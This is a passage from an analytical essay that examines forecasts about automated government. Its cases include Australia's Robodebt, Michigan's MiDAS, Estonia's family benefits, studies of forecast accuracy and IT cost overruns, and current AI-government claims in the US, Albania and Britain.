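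Correcting the figures was hard, although the department's defence was that recipients could always do so. The letter asked people to go online and check what the employer had reported. Someone who confirmed a correct figure of A$26,000 then got the averaged debt, without being warned that this would happen. People who did not reply got it too, and many never saw the letter because it went to an old address. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. Disputing the figure could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

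### Why the warnings failed

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser added that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, was told in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation, and he agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

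By 3 March the proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission pointed out that an honest version would have needed Parliament to change the rules years after people had received their money under them, and Parliament might well have refused.

In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, also warned the government that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in 2017. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that cited no law or court case in support of averaging, then falsely explained why it differed from the earlier opinion. He reported in April that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers quoted him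 for the next two years.

Recipients who appealed to a tribunal often won. The University of Sydney counts 220 rulings that the debts were unlawful. The department corrected those debts but neither appealed the rulings nor stopped averaging. Other recipients could not learn from the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The rulings were feedback in Norbert Wiener's sense, but the department did not use them to correct the system. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, and officials never asked for a final version.

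The Royal Commission attributed much of this to the pressure for savings. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) repeats its remark about how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The Royal Commission also found dishonesty, and a later investigation partly agreed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 cabinet submission and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people investigated, including Morrison, whom the Royal Commission had criticised for not making sure that cabinet was properly informed.

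However, most of the people who ignored the warnings did not need to be dishonest to do so. The savings depended on skipping the enquiries to employers that had made the old reviews reliable, so accepting the legal advice would have meant giving up the savings.

### Refunds and settlements

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first recipient Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, so the court did not rule on her case. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and in November the court declared that her averaged income could not establish a debt.

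Other recipients began a class action. In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. When the court approved that settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", as PPESydney reports. More than half of those compensated received less than A$300, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

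In September 2025 the government agreed to pay the group another A$475 million, after lawyers reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission. The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after they were pursued for debts under the scheme.

### Fast processing, no savings

The capacity claim was largely right. The department had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week. The software calculated debts and sent letters quickly, but these had never been the difficult part of the work. The online service was much less successful. It sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared or counted the same job twice, and the department had to take on large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

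The scheme's speed even let it raise roughly as much in debts as the A$1.7 billion that the 2015 budget had promised in savings. It raised A$1.76 billion in debts against 526,000 people, according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Judged by the debts on the department's books before the refunds, the forecast might have looked like a success.

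But a debt is a saving only if it is real, someone pays it, and collecting it costs less than it brings in. If *N* is the number of cases, *p* the share with a real debt, *d* the average amount recovered from those, and *c* the cost of handling a case, then

saving = *N* × (*p* × *d* − *c*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers review the 20,000 most suspicious files. Eighty per cent contain a real debt, the average debt is A$3,000, and each review costs A$500, so the department gains A$38 million. A planner who assumes the same debt rate and average debt for 800,000 other files, and a computer that handles each for A$50, will forecast a gain of A$1.88 billion. But the officers have already taken the most suspicious files. If only 30 per cent of the rest contain a real debt, the average debt is A$800, and enquiries and corrections raise the cost to A$300 a file, the department loses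 A$48 million on them. A faster computer would increase the loss by processing more of these files.

The Royal Commission found the same errors. Officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and had ignored the likelihood that earlier reviews had already found most of the money. The Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, including winding it up, for a net loss of A$565 million. The 2025 settlement takes the loss above A$1 billion.

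Auditors had also warned early about the savings. In 2017 the Australian National Audit Office's *Management of selected fraud prevention and compliance budget measures* examined seven welfare measures, including the first stage of Robodebt, and judged only two effectively implemented. Neither department involved had properly tracked what the measures saved. According to SBS, the minister, Alan Tudge, replied that all such activities together had saved A$1.44 billion against a target of A$1.07 billion. It was impossible to tell from that combined total whether Robodebt itself worked. The Royal Commission later recommended that departments record the assumptions and data behind savings forecasts, which would at least let someone check *p* and *d* in advance.

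### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt began. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a thirty-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The contract promised better customer service, less manual work, lower costs and the "elimination of data errors" (*Criminalizing the unemployed*, Metro Times, 2015). The agency also planned to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. Charette's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that the project was finished on time and under budget, and that the number of people suspected of fraud soon rose fivefold.

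The legislature's own analysts had given a reason to doubt that fraud was so common. Federal figures for 2009 showed that 7.2 per cent of Michigan's unemployment payments were overpayments, but that fraud accounted for only 0.7 per cent. Yet because the penalties were four times the amount in question, the agency's penalty fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). As the reinforcement thesis would predict, the new system strengthened the agency that had ordered it, at least until the courts and the federal government stepped in.

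A claimant whom Metro Times calls Sue started a job on February 14, 2014. MiDAS spread her pay for January to March evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, so she appeared to have been working while she claimed benefits in January. The state demanded about $2,200 in benefits and $9,000 in penalties, but a judge dismissed the charge.

People often cite a 93 per cent error rate for MiDAS, as Carr (2024) does in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That figure comes from the first cases the state reviewed, in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings were wrong (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The complete review covered 49,910 people (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

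| How the agency had decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these figures imply that about 70 per cent of the findings were wrong. The agency added that most of the people it cleared had received too much money but had not intended to cheat, so the rate measures false accusations of fraud, not mistaken findings of overpayment. But averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in an earlier batch of cases that staff had handled, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

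The lower rate in the second row suggests that investigators caught some errors, though the two groups may have differed from the start. The 44 per cent reversal rate still shows that a human check gives little protection if the investigator starts from the same bad figures. In August 2015 the agency stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases. It later refunded about $21 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 claimants.

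### Estonia's family benefits

Automated decisions can also work well. Since October 2019, parents in Estonia have not had to apply for most family benefits. When they register a birth, the state's Social Insurance Board finds the child in the population register, works out which benefits the family qualifies for, and sends an offer. A parent confirms a few details online, such as the bank account, and the payments begin.

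Income averaging, which Australia used unlawfully, gives the right answer for Estonia's parental benefit. The benefit replaces the income of a parent who stays at home, and the law bases the amount on that parent's average income over an earlier twelve-month period, which tax records can supply.

The evidence on Estonia's system is thinner than the evidence on Robodebt. Most accounts come from the Estonian government or from organisations that promote its digital services, and no inquiry has examined the system as thoroughly as the Royal Commission examined Robodebt, so claims about how much staff time it saves deserve some caution. The central claim, that families receive offers, is easier to trust because thousands of families each year can see whether one arrives.

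Estonia's system succeeded partly because its rule was clear, since a child's age and the number of children in the family leave little to interpret. Australia's rule was also clear, and both governments already held a lot of data. But Estonia's data included the facts its rule required, while Australia had annual totals and needed fortnightly ones.

The consequences of an error also differed. If Estonia's system misses a family, the parents can still apply, although a late payment may be hard on a poor household. A parent who ignores the offer doesn't owe anything as a result. In Australia and Michigan, a recipient's failure to reply counted against them, and the state could take money from their wages or tax refunds before any person had looked at the case.

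However, an error that harms no claimant can go unnoticed for a long time. Charette describes an American system for rating veterans' disabilities that awarded considerably more than human raters would have approved. Staff overrode only 2 per cent of its 1.4 million assessments. Veterans had no reason to complain about generous awards, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that such a system is accurate. To find these errors, someone has to check a random sample of its decisions.

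| Forecast | Kind | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian officials, 2015: software can pursue hundreds of thousands of discrepancies | Capacity | The department handles many times 20,000 cases a year | Came true for letters and calculations, though enquiries needed extra staff |
| Australian officials, 2015: income matching will save A$1.1 billion before costs | Schedule | Savings that remain after refunds | Did not come true: about A$406 million remained |
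| The Canberra Times, after the 2017 audit: savings of A$4 billion are unlikely | Schedule, from sceptics | Savings fall short of that figure | Came true |
| Michigan, 2011: MiDAS will eliminate data errors | Judgement | The state's own review upholds nearly all fraud findings | Did not come true |
| Michigan, before 2013: the agency can cut about a third of its staff | Schedule | Staff numbers after the launch | Came true, though staff took back the fraud decisions in 2015 |
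| Estonia, 2019: parents will get family benefits without applying | Capacity | Offers arrive after a birth without a claim | Came true |

Australia has since tried to supply the missing data. SBS's *Welfare income checks to save billions* describes a budget measure under which the benefits system would automatically receive records of recipients' actual fortnightly pay. This would remove the need for averaging and should prevent many overpayments. The government expected it to save A$2.1 billion over five years.

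## Which kinds of claim came true and which errors recur

Australia hopes to save A$2.1 billion with better pay records. This is another schedule claim, and how much to believe it depends partly on how earlier forecasts turned out. The table lists fifteen earlier forecasts from the seven cases, along with what each forecaster stood to gain.

| Year | Forecast | Stake | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
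| 1845 | *The Times*: London will soon exchange news at once with all important places in Britain | Sold news | Capacity | Came true |
| 1856 | Morse: the telegraph will bring a firmer peace | Had a telegraph business | Harmony | Did not come true |
| 1887 | Thomson: fast messages make an Irish parliament needless | Owed his knighthood to the Atlantic cable | Structure | Did not come true |
| 1930s | Hayek and Robbins: nobody can solve a planned economy's equations in practice | Opposed central planning | Capacity, from sceptics | Did not come true |
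| 1962 | Berg: machines will solve continuous optimal planning | Chaired the Soviet council on cybernetics | Judgement | Did not come true |
| 1962 | Schlesinger: the USSR may have self-teaching computers managing whole industries by 1970 | No clear gain | Schedule and capacity, from an alarmist | Did not come true |
| 1965 | Johnson: programme budgeting will lead to sounder decisions | Had ordered the new system | Judgement | Did not come true |
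| 1966 | Baran: separate record systems will link up and work like one data centre | No clear gain | Capacity, from an alarmist | Came true |
| 1967 | Lange: a computer can solve the equations in under a second | Was defending his side of an old debate | Capacity | Came true late |
| 1967 | CIA: the Soviet network will not be complete until well after 1970 | No clear gain | Schedule, from sceptics | Came true |
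| 1971 | Beer: factories and workers will gain autonomy | Designed the system | Structure | Did not come true |
| 1998 | Congress: 80 per cent of tax returns filed electronically by 2007 | Set the target itself | Schedule | Came true late |
| After 2014 | Foreign critics: every Chinese citizen will have a single score by 2020 | Press and politicians gain from alarm | Schedule and structure, from alarmists | Did not come true |
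| 2015 | Australian officials: income matching will save A$1.1 billion | Needed savings for the budget | Schedule | Did not come true |
| 2019 | Estonia: parents will get family benefits without applying | Promotes its digital services | Capacity | Came true |

Fifteen forecasts are too few to count by kind, so the next table covers all forty-five from the tables for Dubarle's article and the separate cases, plus three from the calculation debate. The table lists a forecast of two kinds under the kind named first. Sceptics have their own rows because they are right when the development they doubted does not happen.

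| Kind of forecast | Came true | Late or in another form | Did not come true | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Schedule | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Structure | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Judgement | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Harmony | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Sceptics on capacity | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sceptics on judgement, dates or savings | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every claim about capacity came true in some form, but no claim about structure, judgement or harmony did. Sceptics were wrong all four times they said a machine could not do a job. They were right all three times they doubted a prediction of a governing machine, a date or a sum of money.

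This pattern is less reliable than it looks because of how the cases were chosen and judged. Each case involves a kind of machine that somebody built and governments used, so the capacity claims were more likely to come true. Hardly anyone writes the history of governing with a device that never worked. The cases also favour famous failures, which makes grand promises look worse. Many of the criteria were set after the outcome was known, when it is hard to be strict with a forecast that turned out well.

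The zero success rate for forecasts about structure is certainly too low. The telegraph moved many decisions from ambassadors to their capitals, but the tables include no forecast of that change. Even if the fifteen failed forecasts were a random sample, they would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18 per cent, because at that rate fifteen failures in a row would still happen one time in twenty.

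### Larger collections of forecasts

A better test is a list of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating was "okay" or better. About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The figure was about 80 per cent in computers and communications, and about 50 per cent or less in every other field.

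Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that the panel gave some of its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and its worst to human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communications equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper, so a forecaster only had to assume that the trend would continue. The perfect score for capacity in the seven cases therefore probably applies to information technology and not to machines in general.

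Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true. He points to a second list of twenty-five "less likely" innovations, to which they gave even odds, "give or take a factor of five". The upper end of that range, five to one, is a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought each item on the main list likelier than that. They said that the book was not an attempt to predict, but that is hard to reconcile with quoting odds.

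Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap between fields. They had ten senior US Army scientists score, from 0 to 1, the accuracy of eighty-one forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

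Those marks are generous. A forecast passed if a tested system existed anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it. Cybersyn's operations room would probably have passed under that rule. Kott and Perconti also removed hedges from statements, excluded those too vague to assess, and did not count inventions that nobody had foreseen. Both worked for the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful.

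Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) judged timing much more strictly in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 as successful only if the event came between 2007 and 2013, within 30 per cent of the predicted wait. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 or 39 per cent of the forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, and only 14 per cent of the longer ones. Much of the difference between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from testing when something would happen instead of whether it would. Fye and colleagues, too, found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data.

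These three collections consist mainly of inventions, so we cannot use them to test claims about power or good decisions. The nearest substitute is Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who were asked, for example, whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. When they forecast three to five years ahead, their accuracy fell towards that of random guessing, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). A much smaller study had more encouraging results. Researchers made eighteen predictions about mental health care in 1981, and Kott and Perconti report that thirteen were right thirty years later. But half of the eighteen were predictions that something would not happen, which are usually more likely to be right, and someone tossing a coin for each prediction would get at least thirteen right about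 one time in twenty.

Muehlhauser had hoped to score a set of old long-range forecasts, but decided the results would not be worth the effort. Most forecasters had given no probabilities, there was nothing to compare their success with, and many forecasts were too vague to score. One, from 1964, was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

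The measured accuracy of vague forecasts depends heavily on who scores them. An admirer of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil credits him with 86 per cent accuracy, but the engineer Dan Luu checked the predictions the admirer had cited and got 7 per cent. Luu gave two other well-known futurists 3 and 10 per cent and could hardly score several more. He attributes their poor records to the habit of applying one big idea to every subject. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky 2022) gives a more favourable assessment. Karnofsky commissioned a study of predictions in the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, which found that Isaac Asimov got about half of his right and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century for humanity, so a respectable record for futurists helps his case.

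These rates differ so much that no single figure deserves much trust. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same judges applied the same standard throughout. Capacity claims about information technology were unusually reliable both in the seven cases and in comparisons between fields within a single study.

### Why the other forecasts failed

In arguing against an Irish parliament, Thomson treated a disagreement as a lack of information. This mistake is easy to make because people who disagree often do have outdated or wrong facts, and a faster machine can help with that. But if they want different things, better information only helps each side understand more clearly what the other wants.

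Forecasters also tend to assume that the people in power want the change. Those people have to provide money, staff and data for a new system and usually lose some freedom of action, while most of the benefit goes to the public or to another office. They can usually resist without refusing openly, by asking for one more review, paying for the machines but not the links between them, or building separate systems, as the Soviet ministries did.

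Another recurring error is treating a demonstration as a working system. In a demonstration, the builders choose the task, prepare the data and stand by to repair whatever breaks. Nobody does this for each of the thousands of routine cases that a working system handles. An announcement is even weaker evidence, since a government can issue a decree before it has bought any computers. The 350 Soviet computer centres that the CIA counted did exist, but most were not connected to any other centre.

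Dishonest data are harder to foresee, because designers usually test a system on figures that nobody yet has a reason to falsify. Once those figures determine someone's budget, bonus or reputation, that person has a reason to distort them, so the data may get worse as the system becomes more important. Beer's friends learned to rig his dials even in a trial where they had only amusement to gain.

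Relying on promoters is a recurring error, even though they are often right about the technology. The people who know most about what a new machine can do are usually building or selling it, but they have no special knowledge of ministries, voters or foreign powers, as Morse's promise of peace showed. Promoters also compete for money, and a sponsor who picks the proposal with the largest promised savings or the earliest date is likely to pick one that overestimates the savings or underestimates the time.

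People inside a project can also judge it too favourably. According to a survey of software professionals described in Budzier and Flyvbjerg's *Double Whammy* (2013), it is reasonable to expect overruns of only 7 per cent in two projects out of three. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suspect that the survey encouraged an overly optimistic view.

Sceptics have their own characteristic error, which is to deny that technology will be able to do something it later does. They often describe existing equipment accurately but wrongly treat its limits as permanent. This mistake is most dangerous in computing, because of the trend Albright describes. Reviewing Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, the economist John Kay writes that someone who projected the past pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected too much in every field except electronics, where they would have expected too little. The error can also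 weaken a good case, as Hayek's argument about arithmetic weakened his better argument about knowledge.

### Late projects and ruinous ones

Forecasters who name dates too early have usually considered the technology but overlooked the time needed to change the law, train staff, correct old records and persuade the last reluctant users. Congress set a target for electronic tax filing to reach in nine years, and it took fourteen.

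Across technology as a whole, though, this error is less common than the famous cases suggest. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. Government computer projects, however, tend to run late, perhaps because their sponsors need to promise an early date to win approval. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, examined 1,355 public-sector information technology (IT) projects with an average budget of $130 million and found that the typical project took 24 per cent longer than planned.

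The typical project also came in on budget. An older, much-quoted report by the Standish Group, a research firm, had found almost no successes among projects above $6 million, but Budzier and Flyvbjerg say that later researchers found no sign of such a crisis and criticised how the firm had collected its data. The real danger was in the 18 per cent of projects that ran more than 25 per cent over budget. The typical project in that group cost 130 per cent more than planned.

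A larger dataset shows the same pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 public and private projects completed between 2002 and 2014. For the public projects, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, but the average was 2.1. Ten projects would produce both figures if nine met their budgets and the tenth cost twelve times its estimate.

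Among projects that cost more than twice the estimate, the overruns follow a power law. The share of them that cost more than *x* times the estimate is roughly

share = (*x*/2)^−1.3

By this formula, of the projects that pass double their estimate, about 41 per cent pass four times the estimate and 12 per cent pass ten times. If overruns followed the bell curve that managers commonly assume, overruns that large would almost never occur. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the cause may be that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one forces changes in the next. In their computer simulation, such chain reactions caused very large overruns.

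The average overrun therefore settles slowly, even over thousands of projects. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) reports an average overrun of 27 per cent in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects. In the 2022 sample it was 80 per cent. The two samples probably differ in other ways, but a jump like this is to be expected when a few extreme projects dominate the total.

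*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) has since compared IT with twenty-two other kinds of project and found that IT has the greatest risk of extreme overruns. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* reports that only about 41 per cent of the 5,360 IT projects went over budget, one of the better records of any kind of project. But 18 per cent went more than 50 per cent over budget, and their average overrun was 453 per cent. The 2025 study fits a fatter tail than the 2022 one, so fat that the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, this makes a past average an unsafe guide to the next project. Many of the projects are probably the same ones as in 2022, so the newer result does not independently confirm the earlier one.

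Sponsors also promise benefits, not just a cost and a schedule. McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects* reports that one in 200 IT projects meets its budget, schedule and expected benefits, though McKinsey is a consultancy and gains when such projects look difficult. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that one American programme had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Twenty-four of them are expected to save a total of $1.06 billion. Eleven have saved $13.5 million so far, about 1.3 per cent of that sum. Many projects are expected to produce their savings later, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

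Managers often resist such comparisons because their own project seems unlike any other. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg et al. (2025) asked the managers of 219 projects to rate out of ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others, and 28 per cent gave a rating of seven or more. Budzier and Flyvbjerg had found that projects described as unique by the people involved were three times as likely to run far over budget. Some of these projects may have been riskier because they really were unusual. Even so, a manager's claim that no reference class applies is a reason to look harder for one.

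### Questions to ask of a forecast

These questions apply to any forecast about automated government, whether it comes from an enthusiast or a critic.

- Is the claim about capacity, structure, judgement, harmony or a schedule, and is the evidence about the same thing? A fast demonstration is no evidence that decisions will improve.
- What observation would show that the forecast was wrong, by what date, and who will check?
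- If the machine is supposed to end a disagreement, do the two sides differ about the facts or about what they want?
- Who would lose money, staff or discretion if the system worked as promised, and could they delay it?
- Has it handled ordinary cases for a year or more without its builders standing by?
- Who supplies the data, why did they first collect them, and what could they gain by changing them?
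- How did the last ten projects of this kind turn out? The worst of the ten matters more than the average.
- Are the promised savings net of refunds, appeals and extra staff?
- What does the forecaster gain if people believe the forecast, and has the same person ever published a list of past misses?
- If the forecaster is a sceptic, is the doubt about what the machine can do or about what people will do with it? Doubts about the machine need checking again every year.

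## Current forecasts of AI-run government

Four recent forecasts about AI in government are specific enough to examine with these questions. Only the American one has reached its deadline and can be scored. Two of the others have no deadline.

| Forecast | Kind | Due |
|---|---|---|
| United States, July 2025: an AI tool will help agencies remove half of all federal regulations | Schedule and capacity | 20 January 2026 |
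| Albania, September 2025: an AI minister will free public tenders of corruption | Harmony and judgement | No date |
| United Kingdom, January 2025: digitising public services could save £45 billion a year | Schedule | No date |
| United Arab Emirates, April 2026: half of the federal government will move to agentic AI within two years | Schedule and structure | April 2028 |

### Half of American regulations

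In July 2025 the *Washington Post* described a presentation by DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting office. An AI tool would review about 200,000 federal regulations, and about 100,000 of them could be eliminated because the law no longer required them, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. Agencies were to finish their reviews by 1 September 2025 and submit formal proposals for repeal by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration (The National CIO Review's *Federal Deregulation Accelerates with DOGE’s New AI-Powered System*). Some reports gave the January date as the deadline for the repeals themselves, but it is fairer to judge the forecast by whether agencies had submitted their proposals by then.

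The tool did speed up part of the work. The *Post* reported that the housing department had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks. But an American agency has to repeal a rule in much the same way as it makes one. It publishes a proposal with its reasons, collects public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final version. Opponents can then sue, and since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling agencies have had to justify a repeal as carefully as a new rule. Software can draft the proposal in minutes, but officials still have to defend it in court, which they can't do if it is wrong about the law. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that some of the tool's output contained such errors.

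The two deadlines were 141 days apart, so agencies would have had to propose about 700 repeals every calendar day to meet the second. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that in July 2026, almost six months after that deadline, the administration published a plan to cut 702 rules, about as many as DOGE's schedule required each day.

The two counts may not be comparable, because DOGE's 200,000 probably refers to sections of the federal code, and one repeal can delete many sections. But the 702 repeals would then have to delete an average of about 142 sections each to reach 100,000, and in July they were still plans, so the forecast did not come true.

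The promised savings also look doubtful. DOGE projected $1.5 trillion in savings from 100,000 repeals, and the 2026 plan projects the same amount from 702. At least one of these figures probably wasn't calculated carefully, although both could be right if a few rules cause nearly all the cost or if the projections measure different things. For comparison, the administration put its savings for the previous year at $211.8 billion and called that a record.

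AI may have contributed little even to the cuts that did happen. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to eliminate ten regulations for each new one, according to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, so they would have cut rules anyway. The people in charge also chose what the software looked for. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) describes government documents about SweetREX, a deregulation tool developed by an associate of Elon Musk. It was instructed to find rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used racial classifications. Jacobin is a socialist magazine and opposes the whole programme, but if its description is right, the tool was selecting rules on political grounds and not just finding those that the law no longer required.

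Critics forecast that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend (Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). A fair test would be whether judges overturn a larger share of repeals drafted with AI than of those drafted without it. That test is possible only if agencies disclose which repeals they drafted with AI.

### Albania's minister for tenders

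In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a software program called Diella as minister for public procurement. Diella, named after the Albanian word for sun, had started as an assistant on the government's website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about tenders from the ministries, and that tenders would then be completely free of corruption. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), the state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama still controls Diella, because a presidential decree made him responsible for it.

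Corruption can happen before or after someone picks the winning bid, and the promise does not account for this. Suppose a hospital needs a scanner, and an importer bribes an official to require a feature that only that importer can supply. The software applies the requirements correctly and impartially to three bids and rejects the two that lack the feature, so the importer wins. Bidders can also agree in advance whose turn it is to win, and an official can approve extra payments after the contract is signed.

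Software could still help a good deal by comparing thousands of past tenders and flagging requirements that only one company ever meets, or prices well above what other hospitals paid. This claim about capacity is quite believable. But someone would have to act on the warnings, and that person might be the official who took the bribe or a colleague.

In November 2026, Diella was still a long way from running all tenders. On the 17th it presented a new system of centralised procurement in a video message (JavaNews.al, *Më pak burokraci*, 2026). The same day, Rama announced that a second AI, Gjoni, would join Diella and handle some procurement processes (*Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”*, 2026). Centralised purchasing will make the original forecast harder to score. If corruption falls, it may be because fewer officials are buying things, which would not require AI.

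To judge Diella's work, an outsider would need a list of the tenders it has handled, with the bids, its recommendations and any decisions that officials changed. One proven bribe would disprove a forecast that tenders will be completely free of corruption, so a less strict test would be fairer. For example, the forecast could count as correct if, by 2030, the share of Albanian tenders with only one bidder has fallen clearly further than in neighbouring countries with no AI minister.

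Prosecutors have opened a large investigation into AKSHI, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere*, which cites OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* reports that the suspicions include rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. The case was still before the courts in September 2026, and a special appeal court was due to rule on restrictions on one suspect (Albanian Insider Agency's *Dosja “AKSHI”/ Apeli vendos nesër për Ergys Agasin* (2026)).

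These allegations concern the agency's own contracts and are not evidence that Diella has favoured anyone. They matter for the forecast because whoever maintains the software can change its instructions or the data it receives. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, but an investigation of the agency's tenders does not establish what Diella's creators intended.

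### Britain's £45 billion

In January 2025 the British government's *State of digital government review* estimated that fully digitising public services could bring savings and productivity gains of more than £45 billion a year, or 4 to 7 per cent of public spending. The review set no date for achieving this, and it is unclear who would check the estimate. In March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, used the figure in a speech about savings from digital reform.

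The government's own trials of AI assistants are some of the best evidence on one part of the estimate. In late 2024 about 20,000 officials used Microsoft's Copilot, which drafts text, summarises documents and takes meeting notes. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, but people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken.

The Department for Business and Trade studied its own trial of 1,000 licences over the same months more closely, asking staff to keep diaries and watching some of them work. Users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than colleagues without the software, although the time saved on emails was very small. They analysed data in spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, but they added that this had not been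 a main aim of the study and that they had collected little data on it. Some people have quoted the result as "AI does not raise productivity", which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

Both trials are also old, since they tested the software of late 2024. A sceptic who still cites them as proof of what AI can't do is repeating the mistake of assuming that current technology won't change. Their more lasting lesson is about converting time saved into money saved.

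Twenty-six minutes is about 6 per cent of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. If half a million civil servants each cost £60,000 a year to employ and all save this much time, the saving is worth about £1.7 billion a year, or 4 per cent of the £45 billion. The same saving for all six million or so public employees, at £50,000 each, would be worth about £17 billion, but many of them are nurses, teachers and police officers who spend much of the day away from a computer. Most of the £45 billion would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as automating whole services or reducing fraud and error.

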